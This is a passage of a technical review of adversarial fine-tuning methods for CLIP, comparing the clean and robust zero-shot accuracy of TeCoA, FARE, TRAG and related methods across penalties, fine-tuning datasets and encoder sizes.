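At the minimum, moving a little weight from one direction to the other brings no gain, so k₁/q₁² = k₂/q₂². The best weights are therefore proportional to √k₁ and √k₂.

To find out how text embeddings vary, TRAG uses the text encoder. The procedure starts with a list of known texts, by default the 1,000 ImageNet category names. For name j, the matrix J_j contains the rates at which the text embedding changes when the numbers representing its n_j tokens change. The weights for that name form the matrix

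$$W_j = \sqrt{\frac{J_j J_j^{\top}}{n_j}}$$

which plays the part of the square roots in the example. For each image, TRAG averages these matrices, giving more weight to names that the original CLIP considers likely for the clean image:

$$M_x = \frac{d\sum_j \pi_j(x)\, W_j}{\sum_j \pi_j(x)\,\operatorname{tr}(W_j)}, \qquad L_{\text{TRAG}} = \Delta r^{\top} M_x\, \Delta r$$

Here π_j(x) is CLIP's probability for name j, d is the number of dimensions, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The normalization gives M_x the same total weight as the identity matrix. Training adds 15 times this penalty to TeCoA's loss. Computing the 1,000 matrices W_j took 6.25 minutes and had to be done only once.

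TRAG penalizes drift only lightly in directions where small changes to the input hardly move the text embedding. This assumes that random changes in the token numbers resemble changes in meaning. A random change will rarely produce another actual word, so this assumption needs evidence. Cui and colleagues compared each penalty's matrix with the variation among category names in the test datasets. Before any fine-tuning, TRAG's matrix resembled this variation more closely than the matrices for feature matching and prediction matching did. The comparison supports TRAG's choice of directions but does not measure its effect on accuracy.

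### Seven methods at 2/255

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with each method at a budget of 2/255, and tested the models with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD at the same budget. The published means cover 16 datasets, including ImageNet. The last two columns exclude ImageNet and were calculated from the individual results.

| Model | Clean, 16 datasets | Robust, 16 datasets | Clean, 15 zero-shot | Robust, 15 zero-shot |
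|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.60% | 0.35% | 65.8% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 49.20% | 26.33% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.08% | 31.99% | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| FARE | 57.09% | 29.34% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 52.57% | 29.32% | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| QT-AFT | 56.07% | 29.86% | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| AGFT | 56.35% | 33.60% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

All six alternatives had higher clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA. On the zero-shot datasets, TeCoA loses 17.1 points of clean accuracy relative to the original CLIP, while TRAG loses 7.0. Much of TeCoA's loss is therefore avoidable at this budget.

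The choice between FARE and AGFT depends on the expected attacks. On the zero-shot datasets, FARE has 1.0 point more clean accuracy and AGFT has 4.0 points more robust accuracy. TGA-ZSR reached 70.53% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.89% for the original CLIP, but lost 14.5 points on the other datasets, so including ImageNet makes its average loss look smaller.

TRAG had the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuned models on 11 of the 16 datasets. PMG-AFT beat it by 0.1 points on EuroSAT. The other four exceptions are all fine-grained, and FARE led on each of them:

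| Dataset | Original CLIP | FARE | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 58.62% | 48.71% | 45.29% |
| Flowers | 66.15% | 52.23% | 49.93% |
| Food-101 | 83.51% | 64.72% | 62.78% |
| Aircraft | 19.17% | 14.94% | 13.47% |

A likely reason is that TRAG, unlike FARE, trains on ImageNet's labels. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* shows a similar pattern in its comparison of labels and captions, where adding labels to FARE did the most visible harm on Cars and Food-101.

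The methods in this comparison share a starting model, source dataset, budget and test, but each used its own training settings, as in the sweep over budgets. Training ranged from two to ten epochs, which could explain some of the differences between methods.

### Penalties within the same training procedure

An ablation by Cui and colleagues removes this problem by keeping TRAG's training procedure, including the classification loss, and changing only the penalty. The means again cover all 16 datasets at 2/255.

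| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.69% | 34.44% |
| Prediction matching | 54.81% | 34.91% |
| Both | 58.72% | 34.44% |
| TRAG, same matrix for every image | 58.92% | 34.66% |
| TRAG, matrices assigned to the wrong names | 58.83% | 34.76% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% |

Feature matching preserved 3.9 points more clean accuracy than prediction matching and lost only half a point of robust accuracy. Adding prediction matching to it changed almost nothing, perhaps because feature matching already penalizes any drift that prediction matching would penalize.

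TRAG improves on plain feature matching by 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points of robust accuracy, far less than it improves on TeCoA. Most of its advantage over the older methods therefore comes from combining some form of feature matching with classification in this training procedure, and a smaller part comes from its choice of directions. Assigning each matrix to the wrong name removed nearly all of the extra clean accuracy, which suggests that the link between names and directions matters.

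Differences this small could come from random variation between training runs, but for TGA-ZSR, Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of only 0.08 points for mean clean accuracy and 0.12 for mean robust accuracy. If TRAG's runs vary as little, most differences in the ablation are larger than chance would produce.

The choice of names matters less. With only CIFAR-10's ten category names as starting texts, TRAG beat all six other methods on both mean clean accuracy and mean robust accuracy. Longer lists raised clean accuracy further. Robust accuracy peaked with ImageNet's 1,000 names and fell slightly with the much longer list from the full ImageNet collection.

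### When a larger drift preserves more

If drift in some directions matters more than in others, a model that drifts further can preserve more of CLIP's matches between images and texts. Cui and colleagues tested this on 500 images from each of the 15 zero-shot datasets. They measured the mean squared length of the drift and the "relation error", the KL divergence between the original CLIP's category probabilities on the clean image and the fine-tuned model's. The categories came from each test dataset, not from ImageNet.

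| Model | Squared drift, clean | Relation error, clean | Squared drift, attacked | Relation error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.161 | 0.433 | 0.194 | 1.187 |
| QT-AFT | 0.172 | 0.449 | 0.202 | 1.119 |
| Feature matching | 0.179 | 0.508 | 0.209 | 1.127 |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.271 | 0.995 |
| Prediction matching | 0.326 | 0.632 | 0.346 | 1.073 |
| PMG-AFT | 0.354 | 0.662 | 0.381 | 1.183 |
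| TeCoA | 0.444 | 0.866 | 0.476 | 1.503 |
| AGFT | 0.599 | 1.167 | 0.613 | 1.500 |
| TGA-ZSR | 0.663 | 0.886 | 0.695 | 1.592 |

On clean images, TRAG's squared drift was 35% larger than feature matching's, but its relation error was 11% lower. On attacked images, FARE had the smallest drift but a mid-range relation error, and TRAG had the lowest relation error.

Drift is still a good guide to relation error on clean images. Across the ten models, including the combination of feature and prediction matching, the rank correlation between the two is 0.95, where 1 means identical order. On attacked images, the correlation falls to 0.54. The direction of the drift thus matters mainly under attack, at least among these methods.

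Relation error cannot substitute for accuracy either. AGFT had the largest error on clean images but 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA. A likely reason is that training on softened targets makes a model less confident. This changes all the probabilities and raises the divergence, even when the categories stay in the same order.

### Whether feature matching helps

Wang and colleagues, who developed PMG-AFT, found that prediction matching worked better than feature matching. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that feature matching, not prediction matching, preserves clean accuracy, and contrasts this with PMG-AFT's results.

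Wang and colleagues tried several versions of their penalty on TinyImageNet at 1/255:

| What the penalty compares | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (TeCoA) | 47.0% | 27.0% |
| Predictions, KL divergence | 55.7% | 32.0% |
| Predictions, Euclidean distance | 48.2% | 27.2% |
| Embeddings, Euclidean distance | 38.3% | 22.9% |
| Embeddings, cosine distance | 53.0% | 24.5% |

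*Finetune Like You Pretrain* started from a different method, AdvFLYP, which fine-tunes a ViT-B/32 on attacked web images and their captions. The tests used AutoAttack at 1/255 on 14 zero-shot datasets.

| Penalty added to AdvFLYP | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| Prediction matching | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| Feature matching | 57.50% | 35.01% |
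| Both | 55.84% | 37.74% |

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that feature matching improved neither clean nor robust accuracy in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. That is true of the Euclidean version, but the cosine version had 6.0 points more clean accuracy and 2.4 points less robust accuracy than TeCoA. This narrows the disagreement between the two studies, but they still differ on which penalty preserves more clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues' ablation provides a third result. The table shows the accuracy with feature matching minus the accuracy with prediction matching, using the cosine version for Wang and colleagues.

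| Study | Fine-tuning data | Difference in clean accuracy | Difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet, labels | −2.7 points | −7.4 points |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | Web images, captions | +3.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Cui and colleagues | ImageNet, labels | +3.9 points | −0.5 points |

All three found prediction matching more robust. On clean accuracy, two of the three favour feature matching.

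*Finetune Like You Pretrain* attributes the disagreement to its noisy web data. Attacks on such images may distort their embeddings, and feature matching would limit that distortion. But Cui and colleagues saw the same advantage in clean accuracy on ImageNet's curated, labelled photographs, so the advantage does not require noisy data.

The reference image is not a convincing explanation either. Cui and colleagues match the original embedding of the clean image, while PMG-AFT matches the original model's output for the attacked one. AdvFLYP, however, also uses the attacked image, in the feature penalty

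$$L_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\|R_\theta(x') - R_0(x')\|_F + \|R_\theta(x') - R_\theta(x)\|_F\Big]$$

where each R contains the scaled embeddings of a whole batch and the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Its first part has the same reference as PMG-AFT, and feature matching still preserved clean accuracy.

The scale of the penalty is a more plausible cause. Euclidean distance between unscaled embeddings can be far larger than a KL divergence with the same nominal weight. It also penalizes changes in embedding length, which do not affect classification. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the Euclidean version had lower clean accuracy than TeCoA. A penalty too large for the learning rate might explain this better than staying too close to the original CLIP, since the Euclidean version was also less accurate than that model.

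Prediction matching has a similar problem. Both papers print its softmax without CLIP's scaling constant of about 100. If the computation also omitted the constant, the penalty for a small drift would be about 10,000 times weaker, because the approximation above contains 1/τ². Two penalties with a stated weight of 1 may therefore differ greatly in strength.

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, give a further reason to doubt that feature matching fails on TinyImageNet. They fine-tune on the same labelled dataset, using a classification loss plus

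$$2\,\big(1 - p_\theta(y\,|\,x')\big)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_0(x)\big) + \big\|f_\theta(x') - f_0(x')\big\|_2$$

averaged over the images. The first part is prediction matching, weighted more heavily when the model gives the correct category a low probability. The second is Euclidean feature matching on attacked images, the type that did worst in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Naghavian and Tavassolipour report higher clean and robust accuracy than PMG-AFT under 100-step PGD. Since they changed both parts, the result cannot show how much feature matching contributed. It does show that the penalty need not be harmful on this dataset.

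The choice of TinyImageNet could still affect the comparison. TeCoA loses some accuracy there through forgetting, and prediction matching may be good at recovering that part. A decisive test would apply both penalties to scaled embeddings on TinyImageNet, ImageNet and web data, vary the penalty weights, and compare the resulting tradeoff curves.

### Results from rival research groups

The papers that introduced PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR, QT-AFT, AdvFLYP and TRAG each report the highest mean robust accuracy for their own method in their main comparison. In three of the papers, the new method also has the highest clean accuracy, and in the other two FARE does. Researchers know how to tune their own method and may run competitors at poor settings, so results from other groups are more informative. The table gives each method's lead over TeCoA in mean clean accuracy, with the developers' own results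 marked.

| Tested by | Source dataset and budget | PMG-AFT | TGA-ZSR | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +8.7 (own) | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +0.8 | +10.6 (own) | +14.0 |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | ImageNet, 1/255 | +2.9 | +1.9 | +8.1 |
| Cui and colleagues | ImageNet, 2/255 | +4.9 | +3.4 | +7.9 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | ImageNet, 4/255 | −0.2 | +7.8 | +7.0 |

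PMG-AFT's lead was largest in its developers' own tests. Yu and colleagues found a lead of less than 1 point using the same source dataset, model and budget, but twice the learning rate. FARE's advantage is much better established because four rival groups each measured a lead of at least 7 points.

FARE's robust accuracy is less consistent. Under AutoAttack, it was 11.2 points lower than TeCoA's in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and 6.8 points lower in Yu and colleagues' tests. It was slightly higher in the other two comparisons. Both studies with poor results for FARE used only two PGD steps in training. FARE's loss and its gradient are both zero at the clean image when fine-tuning starts, so an attack this short may be too weak to teach much robustness. The small budget alone cannot explain the poor results, because FARE and TeCoA were about equally robust when Cui and colleagues trained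 and tested them at 1/255.

The results for TGA-ZSR under strong attacks conflict even more. Yu and colleagues report 42.09% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD and 30.86% under AutoAttack, but the two figures come from different models. They reduced β, the weight of the clean-image penalty, from 0.05 to 0.009 for the AutoAttack test. The higher weight produced the 56.44% clean accuracy in their main comparison. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and found 37.93% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured 10.3% at 4/255, less than half of TeCoA's figure, while Cui and colleagues found 29.32% at 2/255. TGA-ZSR's robustness seems to depend heavily on its settings, and some of its high clean accuracy figures may come from models with little real robustness.

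QT-AFT beat FARE by 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 3.4 points of robust accuracy in its developers' tests. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, its clean accuracy was 1.0 point lower than FARE's and its robust accuracy was 0.5 points higher. With a ViT-B/16, the model QT-AFT's developers used, its clean accuracy was 0.2 points lower and its robust accuracy was 0.7 points higher, at a perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 4/255.

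AdvFLYP also did less well outside its own paper. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 at 2/255 on CC3M, a set of captioned images. AdvFLYP averaged 57.00% clean and 28.98% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, below FARE's 59.37% and 30.14%. PMG-AFT had lower clean accuracy than AdvFLYP (55.51%) but higher robust accuracy (32.46%). AGFT and TRAG had the two highest robust accuracies at 2/255, but those results are not independent because they come from the group that developed both methods.

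## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet roughly halves TeCoA's loss of clean accuracy, mostly because the encoder forgets less. Replacing ImageNet's labelled photographs with captioned web images has smaller effects, and studies disagree on whether it helps or hurts.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* introduced TeCoA as a method that needs only a small training set. ImageNet has 1.28 million images, about 0.3% as many as the 400 million CLIP was originally trained on. Fine-tuning datasets can differ in the number of images, their variety, and the supervision (the text, if any, that training matches with each image). Most available comparisons change at least two of these at once.

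### TinyImageNet against ImageNet

TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, each 64 pixels wide, in 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet and on ImageNet with the same methods, including two versions of their own, SAFT-L and SAFT-M. They trained at a budget of 1/255 and tested with 100-step PGD at the same budget. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, SAFT-L averaged 55.27% clean accuracy and SAFT-M 56.01% over 15 other datasets. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, SAFT-M reached 63.69%.

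These averages cover slightly different datasets. Models trained on either TinyImageNet or ImageNet were also tested on the other, although the two share categories. The table leaves out both datasets, along with PCAM, where a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%. The remaining 13 datasets also appear in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which is the source of the figure for the original CLIP.

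| Model | Clean, from TinyImageNet | Clean, from ImageNet | Robust, from TinyImageNet | Robust, from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on clean images | 53.7% | 63.9% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| TeCoA | 42.6% | 54.3% | 25.3% | 33.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.5% | 55.4% | 26.9% | 34.6% |
| FARE | 60.2% | 59.3% | 19.0% | 32.5% |
| TGA-ZSR | 55.6% | 63.5% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| SAFT-L | 56.4% | 64.2% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
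| SAFT-M | 57.1% | 63.7% | 33.6% | 33.1% |

The original CLIP averages 65.6% on these datasets, so TeCoA lost 23.0 points of clean accuracy when fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and 11.3 when fine-tuned on ImageNet. Every method except FARE kept at least 6 points more clean accuracy with ImageNet than with TinyImageNet.

Training length does not explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs on TinyImageNet (about 1 million images processed) and one epoch on ImageNet (about 1.28 million). But the encoder saw each TinyImageNet image ten times, and TinyImageNet also has fewer categories and much smaller pictures, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences.

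### How much of the difference is forgetting

Fine-tuning on clean images lowered accuracy relative to the original CLIP by 11.9 points with TinyImageNet and 1.8 with ImageNet. TeCoA lost a further 11.1 points with TinyImageNet and 9.5 with ImageNet. So about 10 of the 11.7 points that TeCoA gained from the larger dataset also appear without attacks, while the additional loss that comes with adversarial training shrank by only 1.6 points.

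Forgetting is most severe on the kinds of images that TinyImageNet lacks. On Food-101, the original CLIP scored 83.8%, the model fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images scored 73.8%, and the model fine-tuned on clean TinyImageNet images scored 47.1%. The ImageNet model's average loss was small, but its accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points on Food-101, Flowers and Cars. Gains on CIFAR-100 and a few other datasets partly offset these drops.

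The pattern differs for FARE, which lost 0.9 points more clean accuracy with ImageNet than with TinyImageNet but gained 13.5 points of robust accuracy. Since FARE never trains on labels, it is less likely to lose distinctions that the fine-tuning dataset does not make. ImageNet's wider range of images apparently made it robust to attacks on more kinds of images. A small loss of clean accuracy after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet can therefore mean that the encoder gained little robustness.

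The number of images may matter less than these results suggest. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes a small experiment without attacks, in which a ViT-B/32 trained for ten epochs on 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, or 100,000 images in total, as many as in TinyImageNet. On the same 13 datasets, the model averaged 64.1%, which is 1.6 points below the original CLIP and about level with the model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet. The low learning rate, half that of Zhang and colleagues, may have limited the damage. Still, the result makes it unlikely that TinyImageNet is so harmful because it has only 100,000 images. Its narrow set of categories and low resolution are more likely causes.

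### Richer text for the same images

SAFT changes the supervision but keeps the same images. Zhang and colleagues noticed that an attack that works against one sentence describing a category may fail against another. They attacked ImageNet photographs of six kinds of animal to make them match "A photo of a {label}" less well. Every attack succeeded, but only 64.8% of the attacked images also matched longer descriptions of the animals less well than the clean images did.

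SAFT therefore replaces the single sentence with several. In SAFT-L, a language model answers the question of what each category looks like. In SAFT-M, a model that can process images also receives five example photographs. CLIP's text encoder then ranks the descriptions by their similarity to the category name, and the method keeps the top five. This is meant to remove false descriptions, such as one that gives a dog wings. For an image z and category y, both the attack and the training use the average similarity

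$$\bar{s}_y(z) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \cos\big(\phi(z), \psi(t_y^{(m)})\big)$$

where the t are the five descriptions. The attack lowers this average and training raises it.

SAFT-L takes the rest of its loss function from TGA-ZSR, so comparing the two measures the effect of the descriptions. Across all 15 datasets, the descriptions added 0.7 points of clean accuracy with either source dataset. They added 3.9 points of robust accuracy with TinyImageNet and about 2 with ImageNet.

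The gain in robustness depends heavily on the number of descriptions. Zhang and colleagues varied this number from one to ten and averaged the results over TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 77.8%, but robust accuracy rose from 45.4% with four descriptions to 53.2% with five, then fell to 48.6% with six. TGA-ZSR averages 47.1% on these datasets, more than SAFT-L did with three, four, seven, nine or ten descriptions. It is not obvious why the fifth description should matter so much. Three of these four datasets also count towards the zero-shot average, so choosing five descriptions may inflate SAFT's results.

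The choice of attack is another reason for caution. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of SAFT-L trained on TinyImageNet fell from 35.35% to 30.06%. The ImageNet models have no AutoAttack results. SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, which had almost no robustness under AutoAttack when another group trained it on ImageNet.

### Fine-tuning on web images and their captions

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* argues that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training as closely as possible. CLIP was originally trained to match each picture with its own caption, whereas TeCoA pulls every picture of a dog, for example, towards the same sentence. According to the paper, this difference is likely to weaken CLIP's zero-shot abilities.

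For AdvFLYP, the researchers drew one million image-and-caption pairs at random from the public collection LAION-400M, because CLIP's own training data is not public. The sample is slightly smaller than ImageNet, which keeps the amount of data comparable. The loss is CLIP's original contrastive loss, applied to attacked images:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\big(\log p_i + \log q_i\big)$$

Here N is the batch size of 256, p_i is the probability of choosing the right caption from the batch for attacked image i, and q_i is the probability of choosing the right image for caption i. Each q_i depends on all the images in the batch, so the attack has to optimize the changes to all 256 images together.

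AdvFLYP and TeCoA, both without added penalties, gave these results with a ViT-B/32 at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The averages cover 14 zero-shot datasets, and robust accuracy was measured under AutoAttack.

| | Original CLIP | TeCoA on ImageNet | AdvFLYP on web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean accuracy | 62.0% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 0.1% | 32.2% | 34.9% |
| Cars, clean | 52.1% | 34.1% | 45.0% |
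| Food-101, clean | 83.8% | 55.8% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 57.2% | 40.1% | 48.9% |
| Pets, clean | 87.3% | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| EuroSAT, clean | 38.3% | 27.0% | 23.8% |

Fine-tuning on web data reduced the mean clean-accuracy loss from 10.7 points to 7.8. The largest gains came on Cars, Food-101 and CIFAR-100. AdvFLYP did worse than TeCoA on Pets, where many of the dog breeds were in TeCoA's labelled training data, and did not help with satellite images. FARE, trained on ImageNet without text, still had the highest clean accuracy of the robust models, at 59.5%, but its robust accuracy was only 21.0%.

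According to the paper, feature matching helps AdvFLYP more than it helps TeCoA because web pairs are noisy. The feature-matching penalty raised mean clean accuracy by 3.2 points when AdvFLYP was fine-tuned on web data, but by only 1.0 point when TeCoA was fine-tuned on ImageNet.

This difference fits the explanation but does not establish it, because the loss function changed along with the data. LAION-400M also excludes pairs that CLIP scored as badly matched. A direct test would be to sort the pairs by how well each caption fits its image, then fine-tune separate models on the best and worst matches.

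### Captions or images

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its loss, text and images. Further experiments in the same paper separate some of these effects.

Changing only the loss had little effect. With ImageNet images and category names, the contrastive loss gave 51.7% clean and 31.2% robust accuracy, against TeCoA's 51.4% and 32.2%. But this test puts the contrastive loss at a disadvantage. A random batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same category, and the loss treats each image in such a pair as a wrong match for the other's text, although the texts are identical.

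The researchers also changed the text by captioning every ImageNet training image with an image-and-text model, much as QT-AFT does. The next table compares the model trained on these captions with one trained on category names and one trained on web data. All three use both feature matching and prediction matching.

| Images | Text | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
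| ImageNet | Category names | 54.2% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Generated captions | not reported | 36.9% |
| Web | Original captions | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Captioning the same ImageNet pictures accounts for 3.0 of the 3.9 points of robust accuracy that AdvFLYP gains over fine-tuning with category names, although *Finetune Like You Pretrain* calls this improvement limited. The web images add less than a point on average. They mainly shift robustness between datasets, raising robust accuracy by 5 points on Cars and on scene photographs and lowering it by 5 points on Pets.

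Because the clean accuracy is missing, it is unclear how much captions alone help with ordinary images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found a gain of 1.9 points in the earlier comparison of labels and captions. That is slightly more than the total difference of 1.6 points between category names and web data here, although the model and budget were different.

### CC3M against ImageNet

Cui and colleagues made a second comparison and got a different result. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images with cleaned-up captions. They trained and tested both sets of models with a budget of 2/255, and the averages cover the same 16 datasets.

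| Method | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, CC3M | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 53.38% | 50.89% | 30.18% | 25.90% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.58% | 55.51% | 31.21% | 32.46% |
| FARE | 60.28% | 59.37% | 32.69% | 30.14% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.23% | 56.59% | 33.02% | 27.46% |
| QT-AFT | 60.05% | 59.98% | 33.35% | 32.61% |
| AGFT | 58.68% | 56.88% | 36.25% | 33.90% |
| TRAG | 62.95% | 61.79% | 39.08% | 35.05% |

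Six of the seven methods had lower clean accuracy when fine-tuned on CC3M, and six had lower robust accuracy. Only TGA-ZSR gained clean accuracy, but it lost 5.6 points of robust accuracy. Using CC3M more than doubled the number of images and replaced category names with captions, but it did not generally improve either kind of accuracy.

One bias favours ImageNet because it is one of the 16 test datasets. The models fine-tuned on it had seen its training images, and most had also seen its labels. Each point of accuracy on a single dataset moves the average by a sixteenth of a point, so a 15-point advantage on ImageNet would raise the average by 0.9 points. That would explain most of TRAG's deficit with CC3M, but explaining TeCoA's deficit would require a 40-point advantage.

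FARE and QT-AFT best isolate the effect of the images, because FARE uses no text with either dataset and QT-AFT uses captions with both. Their clean accuracy changed by 0.9 and 0.1 points between datasets, which the bias could explain. At this scale, choosing images from ImageNet rather than the web made little difference to clean accuracy.

The result for TeCoA conflicts with *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. With captioned pairs, TeCoA's loss becomes a contrastive loss between attacked images and their captions, much like AdvFLYP without penalties. Yet switching from ImageNet to captions lowered TeCoA's clean accuracy by 2.5 points, while AdvFLYP beat TeCoA by 2.9 points in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. The two studies differ in encoder, training budget, caption collection and test datasets. If noise were the main problem with web data, CC3M's cleaner captions should have helped. The larger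 training budget may matter more, but neither study tests AdvFLYP's choice of data at several budgets.

### Image and caption retrieval

Fine-tuning on captions may help more with matching images to captions than with classifying images. Cui and colleagues tested their CC3M models on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. The table gives the share of searches in which the top result was correct.

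| Model | Finding the caption, clean | Finding the caption, attacked | Finding the image, clean | Finding the image, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 82.6% | 0.3% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| TeCoA | 69.2% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 34.4% |
| FARE | 78.7% | 52.5% | 61.6% | 39.3% |
| TRAG | 81.1% | 58.7% | 65.8% | 46.7% |

TRAG lost 1.5 points at finding captions for clean images and gained 3.7 at finding clean images for captions. On COCO, another captioned set, it lost 4.0 points and gained 2.5. Robust training therefore does not always lower every kind of clean accuracy relative to the original CLIP. Part of the gain probably comes from fine-tuning on CC3M, which trains the encoder to match images with captions. Measuring that part would require fine-tuning the original CLIP on the same captions without attacks.

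### More pairs from the same source

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* comes closest to testing the amount of data alone. It trains AdvFLYP with both penalties on different numbers of web pairs and finds that clean and robust accuracy rise steadily with the number. Increasing the number of pairs from 100,000 to one million raises mean clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 37.7%.

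If every tenfold increase in data added the same 2.2 points of clean accuracy, matching the original CLIP's 62.0% would take about 700 million pairs, more than CLIP's original training set. Two data points are too few to establish that rate, and the gain may shrink or grow at larger scales.

Even in this experiment, the larger run probably trained for more updates as well as on more pairs, which could explain some of its advantage. Training stopped when robust accuracy on TinyImageNet had not improved for ten epochs, and an epoch over one million pairs has ten times as many updates as one over 100,000.

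### Testing the amount of data alone

None of these experiments varies only the number of images over several orders of magnitude. An experiment that did could fine-tune on nested random subsets of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million image-text pairs from the same web collection. It would keep the encoder, loss, perturbation budget and number of training steps fixed, with no early stopping. Each run would have to process at least 10 million images to cover the largest subset, so the run on the smallest subset would go through it at least 1,000 times.

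Every subset would also need a control model trained just as long on clean images. If the control and the robust model improved together as the data grew, the larger subsets would mainly be preventing forgetting. If the difference between them shrank, more data would be reducing the accuracy lost to robustness itself, as Raghunathan and colleagues' analysis suggests. Repeating the series with FARE's loss, which ignores the captions, would show whether the gain depends on additional text or only on additional images.

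Testing the effect of category variety requires a separate series of experiments with a fixed number of images. For example, CLIP could be fine-tuned on 100,000 ImageNet images drawn from 100, 200 or all 1,000 categories, both at full resolution and shrunk to 64 pixels. This would show whether TinyImageNet's small number of categories or its low resolution reduces zero-shot accuracy more.

The main series needs little compute with a ViT-B/32. Zhang and colleagues report that TeCoA with two-step PGD took 801 seconds to process TinyImageNet's 100,000 images on a single A100 graphics card. At that speed, a run over 10 million images would take about 22 hours, and the four adversarial runs would take less than four days in total.

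## Comparisons across model sizes

With FARE at 4/255, a ViT-L/14 lost less clean accuracy than a ViT-B/32, both in percentage points and as a share of its original accuracy. At 2/255, however, two encoders larger than ViT-L/14 lost slightly more than it did. The comparisons cover few sizes, and the encoders often also differ in patch width, pretraining data or length of training.

### ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 at 4/255

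Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders with FARE and tested them on the same 13 zero-shot datasets.

| Encoder | Original, clean | FARE-4, clean | Loss | Loss as a share of the original | FARE-4, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 64.1% | 48.6% | 15.5 points | 15.5 / 64.1 = 24% | 21.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.1% | 61.1% | 12.0 points | 12.0 / 73.1 = 16% | 32.4% |

The larger encoder lost 3.5 points less clean accuracy and was 10.5 points more accurate under attack, so its smaller loss did not come from being less robust. Tuning is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers chose their training settings on the smaller encoder and reused them for the larger one.

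Making the two encoders adversarially robust raised their error rates by similar factors. The share of misclassified images rose from 35.9% to 51.4% for ViT-B/32, a factor of 1.43, and from 26.9% to 38.9% for ViT-L/14, a factor of 1.45. The larger encoder may therefore have lost fewer percentage points of accuracy mostly because it made fewer errors to begin with.

Some of the benefit could also come from ViT-L/14's finer patches and not from its larger network.

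### Separating size from patch width

ViT-B/16 helps to separate the effect of network size from that of patch count, because it has nearly the same network as ViT-B/32 but uses four times as many patches. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a test-time defence and compare it with TeCoA and FARE on 16 datasets, using ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The means below for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are weighted means of the paper's averages for four groups of datasets.

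| Encoder | Original, clean | FARE, clean | FARE's loss | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.5% | 45.3% | 15.2 points (25%) | 39.8% | 20.7 points (34%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.6% | 50.1% | 13.5 points (21%) | 43.6% | 20.0 points (31%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.8% | 56.5% | 13.3 points (19%) | 49.9% | 19.9 points (29%) |

TeCoA and FARE both lose a smaller share of the original accuracy at each step. In percentage points, TeCoA's loss barely changes, while FARE's falls by 1.9, of which 1.7 come with the finer patches of ViT-B/16 rather than with the larger network.

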